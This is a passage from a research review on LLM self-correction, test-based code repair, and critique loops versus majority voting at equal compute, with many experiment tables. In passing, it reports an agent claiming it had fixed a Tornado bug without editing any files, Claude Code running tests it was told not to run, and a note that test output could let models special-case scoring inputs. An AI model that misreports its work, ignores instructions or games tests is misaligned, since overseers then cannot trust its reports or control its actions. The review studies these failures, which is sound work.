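Five further tests used two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. The apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the content part of the gain was exactly zero in every test. The sample is small, but it shows how misleading a simple before-and-after score can be.

The same problem might explain part of the 25-point gain that Zhang measured for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The model started at only 17.4%, while Silver and colleagues found that Command R7B, a model of similar size, scored 88% on the same benchmark. Lack of ability seems unlikely to explain so many wrong answers, so some of Llama's first answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong format.

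The best case for unaided correction comes from tasks where a model can check its answer against explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models at zero temperature. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses one by one. Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were at the other extreme, because a model that lacks the knowledge has little to check its answer against.

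The fix and break rates below are calculated from counts that Stav and colleagues published in June 2026. The last row shows results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fix / break | HLE accuracy | HLE fix / break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
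| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Self-correction worked there, although badly formatted first answers could have inflated some of the gains.

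Every model's score also rose on HLE, though only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. The mechanism looks quite different here. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because it had so few right answers at first. This looks more like answering again than correcting. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether another use of the same computation would have done better.

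They looked for the same pattern within BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Two language models rated each kind of task on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it required. Both ratings correlated with the gain from revision, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. On tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, revision improved performance little or made it worse.

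Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words. There is no single right clue and no simple way to verify one in advance. Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored higher with revision, so revision can help even in a game without clear right answers, but the model must sometimes keep its first clue.

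## Repairing code with test results: a placebo-controlled experiment

Code is well suited to outside feedback because a computer can run it and report what went wrong. Reflexion's agent had to write its own tests, and some were faulty. When a task comes with reliable tests, the model can see how its code actually failed, including the input, the expected result and the actual result. Most coding agents now work this way. But as with any critique loop, part of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback.

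### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging a few weeks after Reflexion and Self-Refine. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model explains the program in words before revising it. The prompt contains worked examples of the procedure. Programmers call the human version rubber duck debugging, because explaining code line by line to a rubber duck often exposes the bug.

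In one of the paper's examples, the task is to list customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The model's first database query joins the two conditions with "or". The model then explains the query and finds that it returns customers with either status, so it changes "or" to "and". The new query returns nothing because no single order has two statuses. Finally, the model writes a query that finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those who appear in both.

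Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of feedback. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 500 MBPP tasks and on translating 560 functions from C++ to Python.

| Feedback | MBPP | C++ to Python |
|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Only whether the program passed | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Test results | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| Test results and the model's explanation | 80.4% | 90.4% |
| Best result without running any tests | 76.4% | 78.4% |

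On MBPP, telling the model only that its program was wrong added 6.0 points, and giving it the test results added another 1.8. On translation, the gains were 3.6 points and a further 7.9. Test results probably helped more on translation because many translation errors come from differences between the two languages, which are easier to see when the program runs.

Self-Debugging also needed fewer samples. On database questions, which had no tests, debugging one program was as accurate as choosing among 16. But the table doesn't include the most important control here, in which GPT-4 writes new programs until one passes the same tests.

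### Repair on a fixed budget

Olausson, Inala and colleagues added that control two months later in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). If the model wrote $n$ initial programs and $r$ repairs of each, they compared the result with $n + nr$ fresh programs, so that both methods had the same number of programs.

Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles ranging from introductory to competition level. With ten first programs and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Starting from many different programs worked better than repeatedly repairing a few. GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on the same problems. They point out that an easy problem is easy to repair but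 also easy to solve afresh, so it is hard to predict which will work better.

They also found that GPT-4's repairs passed more often when people explained the errors. Sixteen people wrote explanations of what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With these explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. On competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80.

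In these experiments, the repair prompt combined the old program, the error message and an explanation, so the results don't show what each part contributed.

### Four ways to retry

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these parts with a placebo, a notice that the program was wrong with no information about how.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of programming models, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights (1.5B, 3B and 7B). The tasks were the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task at temperature 0. If that program failed, the model retried up to eight times at temperature 0.8 and stopped at the first success. All four conditions started from the same first program.

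| Condition | Added to the original task on each retry |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | Nothing |
| Bare notice | The failed program and a statement that it is wrong |
| Test output | The failed program, with the failing input, expected result and actual result |
| Reflection | The same as test output, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing first |

Comparing a fresh attempt with the bare notice shows the effect of seeing the old program. Comparing the notice with test output shows whether the details of the failure help, and comparing test output with reflection shows whether writing a diagnosis helps.

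| Share of tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The choice of baseline reverses the conclusion for the 1.5B model. Test output raised its score by 12.2 points over no retry but left it 6.1 points below fresh attempts. Of the 164 tasks the model failed at first, fresh attempts solved 69, while each of the other three conditions solved 46.

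At 7B, reflection solved 313 tasks and fresh attempts solved 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens at 7B and 5.5 times as many at 1.5B. These figures understate the difference because they exclude the tokens read from the old program. Generally, about half of the gain came within the first two retries.

The details of the failure added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over the bare notice at the three sizes. None of these differences was statistically significant, although 378 tasks are too few to rule out a benefit of two or three points.

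The same tests determined when to stop and scored the programs. The scores are therefore not strictly pass@1, although Verma calls them that. The test output also revealed inputs from the scoring tests, so a model could have written a program that handled those inputs as special cases. This would have favoured test output over fresh attempts, yet fresh attempts still did better.

### Anchoring

Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its old program tends to write much the same program again. Verma scored the similarity of consecutive attempts from 0 to 1 and counted pairs above 0.95 as nearly identical. When the model saw its old code, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

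A retry is wasted if it repeats a program that has already failed. Suppose each new program has a 10% chance of passing. Eight retries that each produce a new program then have a 57% chance of including at least one that passes. If half of the eight retries repeat an earlier failure, only four programs are new, and the chance falls to 34%.

Reflection reduced the share of nearly identical programs by about a third. It also scored at least as high as the other two conditions that showed the old code. This fits the explanation, since a model that has written down why an approach failed may be more likely to abandon it.

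A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt for the first program and found no significant effect. This makes distraction a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because the test covered a single attempt, while the losses from seeing old code built up over as many as eight retries. The 1.5B model's score did drop by 2.4 points with the examples, and a small loss like that could grow over several retries.

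Similarity is also an imperfect measure of wasted work. Changing "<" to "<=" leaves a program nearly identical but may be exactly the right repair. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) reports a stricter measure, the share of attempts that left the program unchanged. In its targeted method, the model rewrote only the part of the program that was most suspicious based on test results. This method reproduced the old program in 48.9% of attempts, compared with 10.2% for fresh attempts. Among attempts that did change the program, 8.5% succeeded with the targeted method and 11.3% with fresh attempts. Repetition therefore explains much of the targeted method's disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

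The problem also occurs outside code. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes repeated answers as a common failure of methods that build each new answer on earlier ones.

### Anchoring and the skill of the model

Verma repeated the experiment to rule out two other explanations. The main runs stored the models' weights at reduced precision to fit them on a consumer graphics card, which might have made the models worse at using a long prompt. At full precision, the 1.5B model still scored 6.3 points lower with test output than with fresh attempts, almost the same gap as before. The penalty might also have been peculiar to Qwen, so Verma tested DeepSeek-Coder, which comes from another developer. It too scored lower with test output than with fresh attempts, by 11.4 points for the 1.3B version and 2.9 points for the 6.7B version, though the 2.9-point difference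 was not significant.

The next table compares the bare notice with fresh attempts for all six configurations. The last column is the number of tasks lost divided by the number that the model failed at first.

| Model | Solved at first | Loss in points, all tasks | Loss as a share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
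| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6% |

The models that solved fewer tasks on the first attempt generally had larger penalties, with a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt accuracy and the size of the penalty. Verma argues that anchoring hurts a stronger model less because its failed programs are better starting points.

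This correlation is partly arithmetic, because models retry only the tasks they fail, so the loss can be larger for a model that fails 80% of tasks than for one that fails fewer. When the loss is measured as a share of failed tasks, it is about the same for the four weakest configurations and falls only for the two strongest, and the correlation drops to about 0.6. It's still plausible that the penalty disappears in better models, but the evidence for this comes mainly from those two configurations.

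### A second placebo experiment

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. It covered 290 hard cases. In each case, a model had already written eight programs, none of which passed the basic tests. The model then got four more attempts in each condition.

| Added to the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
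| The old program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| The old program and generic advice in the same format | 11 |
| The old program | 8 |

Showing the model only its old program again made it do worse. Unlike in Verma's experiment, the test results clearly helped. The model solved 26 cases when the prompt included real test failures and 11 when it included generic advice instead. The real failures offset the harm from seeing the old code, but no condition did better than starting afresh. The benefit may not be reliable, because the effect reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases.

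Anchoring doesn't easily explain the row without the old program, where the model had no code to copy but still solved only 15 cases, compared with 26 for fresh attempts. If that difference is real, lists of failures can worsen a small model's results in some other way, perhaps by making it focus on a few inputs instead of the whole task.

### Stronger models on short programs

Verma's advice that small agents should retry instead of repairing their code doesn't carry over directly to strong models. In *KernelBench* (2025), models wrote programs for graphics processors, with ten calls per problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, consistently improved when it was given the results of running its programs, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B didn't always benefit.

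In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to four rounds of repair with error messages raised every model's score, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. On HumanEval, repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of the stronger models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B. Some gains may come from fixing an answer's format. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text had sometimes kept the grading program from extracting its code.

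Reflection also beat a fresh attempt on the first retry in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on optimisation programs, which used more recent models. But useful guidance need not come from the failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested agents that act by writing short programs, and these agents needed better instructions, which a designer could have supplied before anything went wrong. When the agents wrote a fresh program on each retry, they succeeded within six attempts in 73.1% of 700 scenes. Guidance compiled for each retry raised this to 89.6%, and a fixed template for the task did just as well, at 90.1%. Including the template in the prompt from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, and the final rate was 92.4%.

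### Whole repositories

A repository is the full collection of files that make up a piece of software. An agent that repairs one searches the files, edits them and runs tests, often many times within a single attempt. Its fresh attempts therefore include test output, unlike those in Verma's experiment.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 real bugs from Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix each bug six times, and 181 attempts failed. For each failure, the agent started again from the original files with different information about what had happened.

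| Information about the failed attempt | Failures fixed, of 181 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Shortened transcript | 71 |
| Lesson written by the model | 67 |
| Automatic digest of the test results | 64 |
| Lesson and digest | 72 |

Every kind of memory did better than none, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The uncertainty intervals run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 19. This rules out losses as large as those Verma found in the smallest models, but a small loss is still possible. A written lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised, though it required an extra model call. The transcript alone added about $0.004 to a retry that cost $0.021, and the lesson added $0.009.

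The failures also looked different from those of small models. In one case, the agent said it had fixed a bug in the web framework Tornado but hadn't changed any files. All five retries then fixed the bug, including the one with no memory. Across the experiment, retries with memory were less likely to end without an edit.

In a follow-up, a bare notice of failure made no significant difference, and the larger GPT-5.4's repair rate was 7.1 points lower with the notice than without it. GPT-5.4 mini's repair rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the notice, so the transcript's content may matter. This was the only significant result among 12 planned comparisons, and it did not clearly replicate with GPT-5.4.

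Ye and colleagues also ran each project's full set of tests and found that retries given earlier test results failed tests unrelated to the original bug more often than retries without them. An agent that concentrates on the failures in its prompt may break other parts of the code.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of each agent, one that could run tests freely and one that had instructions not to and lacked the software that the tests needed. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of open-source software, with 100 each from its Lite and Verified portions.

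| Agent and benchmark | No test runs | Unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Verified | 73% | 75% |

Running tests raised the share of tasks solved by 1.25 percentage points on average, and none of the differences was significant. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens, but Codex saved far less. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests after being told not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified run with test commands blocked. It solved 63% of the tasks, four points fewer than with unlimited test runs. With only 100 tasks in each comparison, a real benefit of a few points could easily go undetected.

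The agents often didn't need the feedback, since they finished 54% to 66% of tasks with a single edit. Between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs passed the agent's own checks and then failed the official ones. Reflexion had the same problem with false passes on MBPP. The experiment therefore shows that tests chosen by the agent added little on these bugs, but it leaves open whether reliable tests would add more.

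These tasks are also no longer hard for the best agents. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026, leaving very few failures for a second attempt to fix.

### Work that is hard to check by reading

Test output seems to matter more when a model can't easily tell whether code will work by reading it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents had to write programs that detect security flaws in other programs. With real output from the compiler and the analysis tools, an agent produced valid results on 239 of 300 tasks. With only neutral acknowledgements that its commands had run, it produced valid results on 100. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the two runs differed in date, context limit and other settings, but it is far larger than any gap Lin and colleagues found.

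*RSI-PDEbench* (2026) reports similarly large gains on 210 tests of programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow. With repeated runs and numerical feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 91.9% of the tests and GPT-6.1 passed 90.0%, up 60 and 53 points from a single run. The whole procedure is therefore useful to current models, but the baseline didn't get the same number of fresh attempts. The paper notes that exploration and feedback changed together, so the gain can't be credited to the feedback alone.

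Even strong models can stay with one design for too long when a program has to be fast as well as correct. *LLM4LLM* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 on 100 problems from KernelBench. After ten rounds of feedback, all three models had a correct program for every problem. But in several settings, repeated sampling found faster programs than the feedback loop did, because the loop often kept repairing its first workable design for many rounds. The best results came from restarting periodically with a short record of lessons from earlier attempts. That version had up to 15 trials, compared with ten for the plain feedback loop, so the extra trials may explain part of its lead.

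## Critique against repeated sampling at equal cost

Counting only attempts understates the computation a critique loop uses, because the model also has to write the critiques. Self-Refine with three rounds needs seven model calls to produce four answers. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found that on mathematics problems it generated five or six times as much text as a single answer. A debate between three copies of a model generated eight or nine times as much.

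Generating more text tends to raise accuracy even without critique, as majority voting shows. To show that its critiques help, a loop therefore has to be more accurate than a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute, not just more accurate than a single answer.

### Twenty calls per question

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, ran this comparison for several methods, including Reflexion. They allowed each method at most 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. That was enough for a vote over 20 answers, or for ten Reflexion answers with nine reflections in between.

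"Reasoning in Token Economies" compares majority voting over repeated samples with Reflexion and multi-agent debate, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets. Voting generally beat the other two methods on four datasets and matched them on HotPotQA. Reflexion came last of the three, and its accuracy could fall as the budget grew. It beat voting by a wide margin when it could use an answer key to see which answers were wrong, but that comparison is unfair because voting had no key. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, Reflexion did only slightly better than when they were judged at random.

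GPT-4's verdicts on answers show why. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Verdicts correct | Correct if it had approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| CommonSenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 91% |
| HotPotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | 67% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 55% |
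| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | 44% |

MATH and TheoremQA (a set of university-level problems) were the only benchmarks on which GPT-4 clearly beat a baseline that approved every answer. A loop that retries only the answers its judge rejects would not retry most wrong answers. Letting GPT-4 reason before its verdict barely helped, raising its accuracy from 78.8% to 79.4% on a small test set.

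A vote needs no judge, but it does need the model to be right often enough. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. The chance that a vote over an odd number $n$ of answers is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With nine answers, $P$ is 73% if $p$ is 0.6 but 27% if $p$ is 0.4. As $n$ grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Voting therefore makes the model worse on questions it usually gets wrong, and it raises the overall score only if it helps on more questions than it hurts. When there are many possible wrong answers, though, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

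Wang and colleagues found one clear exception to voting's strong results. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes partial solutions, judges them and continues the promising ones. On the Game of 24, which asks for a way to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic, GPT-4 did far better with this method than with voting, even at the same budget. Its accuracy fell steeply when a random choice replaced the judging. GPT-3.5, however, did worse with Tree of Thoughts than with voting.

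Wang and colleagues gave no margins of error for any of these results. Mirzaei estimates that with 100 questions the margin on each difference would be roughly 3 to 8 points either way, which is large enough that chance could hide or produce many of the effects.

### Building and reading the baseline curve

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. No method had access to the correct answers. Mirzaei measured cost as the average number of tokens the model wrote per question, including every critique, reflection and verdict.

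A majority vote can use any number of answers, so it has a curve of accuracy against cost rather than a single score. Mirzaei built this curve.

1. The model wrote 16 independent answers to each question.
2. A program drew $N$ of the 16 at random, took the most frequent answer, and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens the $N$ answers had used. It repeated this 200 times and averaged the results.
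3. Doing this for eight values of $N$ from 1 to 16 gave eight points on the curve.

If a method's cost $c$ falls between the costs of votes over $N$ and $M$ answers, a straight line between those two points gives the accuracy to beat:

$$A(c) = A_N + \frac{c - c_N}{c_M - c_N}\,(A_M - A_N)$$

On MATH-500, voting raises the 7B model's accuracy from 67.9% with one answer (536 tokens) to 74.4% with 16 (8,578 tokens). Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens per question, about as many as 4.9 answers, and scored 66.7%. Voting with the same number of tokens gives 73.0%, interpolated between the results for four and six answers. Self-Refine scored 6.3 points lower (95% interval 2.0 to 11.1).

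The next table gives the results for all three sizes. "Forced Reflexion" is a version that always reflects and retries three times. The single answer and both critique methods used temperature 0, while the votes used 0.7.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
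| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer. Its three rounds of critique evidently fixed as many answers as they spoiled, or changed nothing. Self-Refine lost because using the same number of tokens for repeated sampling would have given a better result.

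Mirzaei made 36 comparisons of this kind, covering seven methods at the two smaller sizes and four at 7B. No method was reliably better than voting at equal cost, and ten results were reliably worse. Ten of the comparisons are weak evidence about critique because they involve methods that generate about as much text as a single answer. The 18 comparisons in which the model always judged or rewrote its own work are more informative. All 18 came out below voting, and they include all ten of the reliably worse results.

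The count of ten accounts for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. With a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only two losses remain significant: forced Reflexion at 7B on MATH-500, and a method at 3B that has the model choose among its own answers.

Two features of the design favour the critique methods. The vote's true curve flattens as it rises, so a straight line between two points on it runs slightly below it and makes the vote look a little weaker. The design also doesn't count the text the model reads, which includes its own earlier work in a critique loop but only the question in a vote.

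The token limit also puts these methods at a disadvantage. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and on MATH-500 it sometimes ran out before stating an answer. A vote can still succeed if a few of its answers are unfinished, but a method that returns one answer fails if that answer is unfinished. Mirzaei also looked at only the 109 MATH-500 questions that the 7B model finished with every method. On these, Self-Refine's shortfall shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The method that chooses among its own answers went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, which was significant. These questions are easier than average, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the token limit probably explains part of the vote's advantage on MATH-500.

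### The same eight answers, judged or counted

That choosing method, called best-of-N, allows a more direct test. The model writes eight answers, reads them all and names the one it judges most likely to be correct. Mirzaei took the same eight answers and counted how often each one appeared, so the two results differ only in how the winner was chosen.

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Mirzaei gives for the questions where the judge and the count disagreed.

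| Model and benchmark | Model judges | Count | Difference in points (95% interval) | Only the judge right | Only the count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) | 1 | 27 |
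| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) | 2 | 4 |

With the 3B model on MATH-500, the judge did worse than a random pick, since a single answer from that model was right 55.7% of the time. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, so it often chose by position rather than content.

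The gap between judging and counting nearly vanishes at 7B. Mirzaei argues that this is mainly because larger models agree with the majority more often, not because they judge better. On MATH-500, the judge departed from the most frequent answer on 55 questions at 1.5B, 48 at 3B and 24 at 7B. When the two differed and one was right, it was more often the most frequent answer at every size. The judge would have to be right in more than half of such cases to overtake counting, but at 7B there were only 11 across both benchmarks, too few to say how a larger model would do.

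### The loop that never ran

In Mirzaei's version of Reflexion, the model answers, labels its answer correct or incorrect, and reflects and retries only if the label is "incorrect". The 1.5B model labelled all 300 of its answers correct, although more than half of those on MATH-500 were wrong. It therefore never wrote a reflection, and the method produced only a single answer and a short verdict for each problem.

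Reflexion's score on this model looked good. It was 3.9 points higher on GSM8K than a vote using the same number of tokens, but Reflexion used only 323 tokens, so the vote had little more than one answer to count. Mirzaei noticed the problem by recording how often Reflexion retried. On the 3B model, it retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

The forced version therefore skips the verdict and always runs three rounds of reflection and retrying, to test whether reflections help once the model writes them. With the 1.5B model, it scored 5.0 points below the vote on GSM8K and 9.0 points below it on MATH-500.

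The idle Reflexion also gives a rough measure of noise. It should have scored the same as the single answer on GSM8K, but it got 74.0% compared with 72.0%. Reflection did not cause this difference of three questions out of 150, so differences of a point or two in these results mean little.

Neither version is quite the method that Shinn and colleagues tested, because neither gives the model an outside sign of failure. Mirzaei's experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model uses a real failure signal when it reflects.

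### How far the result reaches

These results all come from small models in one family, none of them trained to judge or revise. Each method used one prompt and one fixed number of rounds. Tuning those settings would have required the correct answers, but a better critique prompt might still narrow the gap. Mirzaei prompted the judge to give its choice in a single line, and scoring each answer separately against a list of criteria might work better.

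Mathematics also suits voting unusually well, because a program can count matching final answers. Essays and proofs have no most frequent version to return, so the simple alternative to critique is to keep an arbitrary answer, which is much easier to beat than a vote. Self-Refine's best results were on open-ended writing, so Mirzaei's findings don't contradict them.

### Revising in sequence or sampling in parallel

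The broader question is whether a model should write each answer with the earlier ones in view, which researchers call sequential sampling, or write them all independently, which they call parallel sampling. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the better choice depends on how hard the problem is. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers and tested it on MATH, using the same number of answers for each method.

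Revising in sequence was slightly better overall than sampling in parallel. Spending the whole budget on revision worked best on easy questions. On hard ones, a mixture worked best, with several independent first answers and a chain of revisions from each. This makes sense because a first answer to an easy question is often nearly right, while a hard question may need a different approach. By choosing the mixture to suit each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched or beat parallel sampling with as few as a quarter of the answers, for example 64 instead of 256.

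That saving excludes the large amount of compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, for which the researchers drew 2,048 answers per question. The revising model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so they used a vote or a trained verifier to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of returning the last one. Their result supports combining revision with selection in a model trained to revise, but it provides little evidence about prompting an ordinary model to criticise itself.

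The strongest result in favour of sequential work comes from Sharma and Chopra's *The Sequential Edge* (2025). They compared sequential and parallel answering on five open models with equal token limits, and the sequential approach did better in 43 of 45 cases. With six answers to each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% when it wrote them in sequence and 30.0% when it wrote them in parallel and a vote decided the final answer.

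A gap that large probably comes from the token limit rather than from good self-criticism. Each answer could be at most 4,096 tokens long, and competition problems often need more reasoning than that. A model answering in sequence can continue from unfinished work, while a parallel answer that reaches the limit is lost. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the sequential lead was under 5 points in most cases. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

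Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models much more room and got the opposite result. They tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on both. On AIME, asking the models to answer again worked better than asking them to find problems with their answers.

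They then tested three explanations for the gap.

- The parallel method might win only because it ends in a vote or a selection. Adding the same step to the sequential method narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it.
- The longer prompt might confuse the model. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt left its accuracy on programming problems at about 62% to 63%.
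- Seeing old answers might stop the model from trying anything new. Sequential answers were indeed more alike than parallel ones, much as small coding models tend to repeat a failed program that they can see.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the third explanation matters most. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as the answer to a counting problem whose correct answer was 735, then repeated its argument almost word for word and gave 147 again.

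When models doing programming tasks saw the errors from every test, including the hidden tests used for scoring, sequential sampling caught up with repeated sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the two smaller models. Feedback this complete is rarely available in real tasks.

This comparison matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens. With earlier answers in view, the models reasoned much less before answering, so the sequential runs produced less text and may have used less compute. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports that, for two somewhat older reasoning models generating the same number of tokens, parallel sampling did much more to raise the share of questions with at least one right answer. Turning that into a higher score still requires a way to pick the right answer. Parallel answers can also arrive sooner because a computer can generate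 them at the same time. In one test in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than a vote among parallel answers, but the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

### Stronger models

Comparisons on stronger models rarely match costs exactly. Of these, *ATLAS* comes closest to repeating Mirzaei's test. It compares several ways of using extra computation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 expert questions from HLE-Verified (a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam), 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 388 visual puzzles from BabyVision.

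| Method | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 48.0% | 77.1% | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| Majority vote over eight answers | no vote | no vote | 83.3% | 23.2% |
| Model reads eight answers and writes a final one | 58.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 23.2% |
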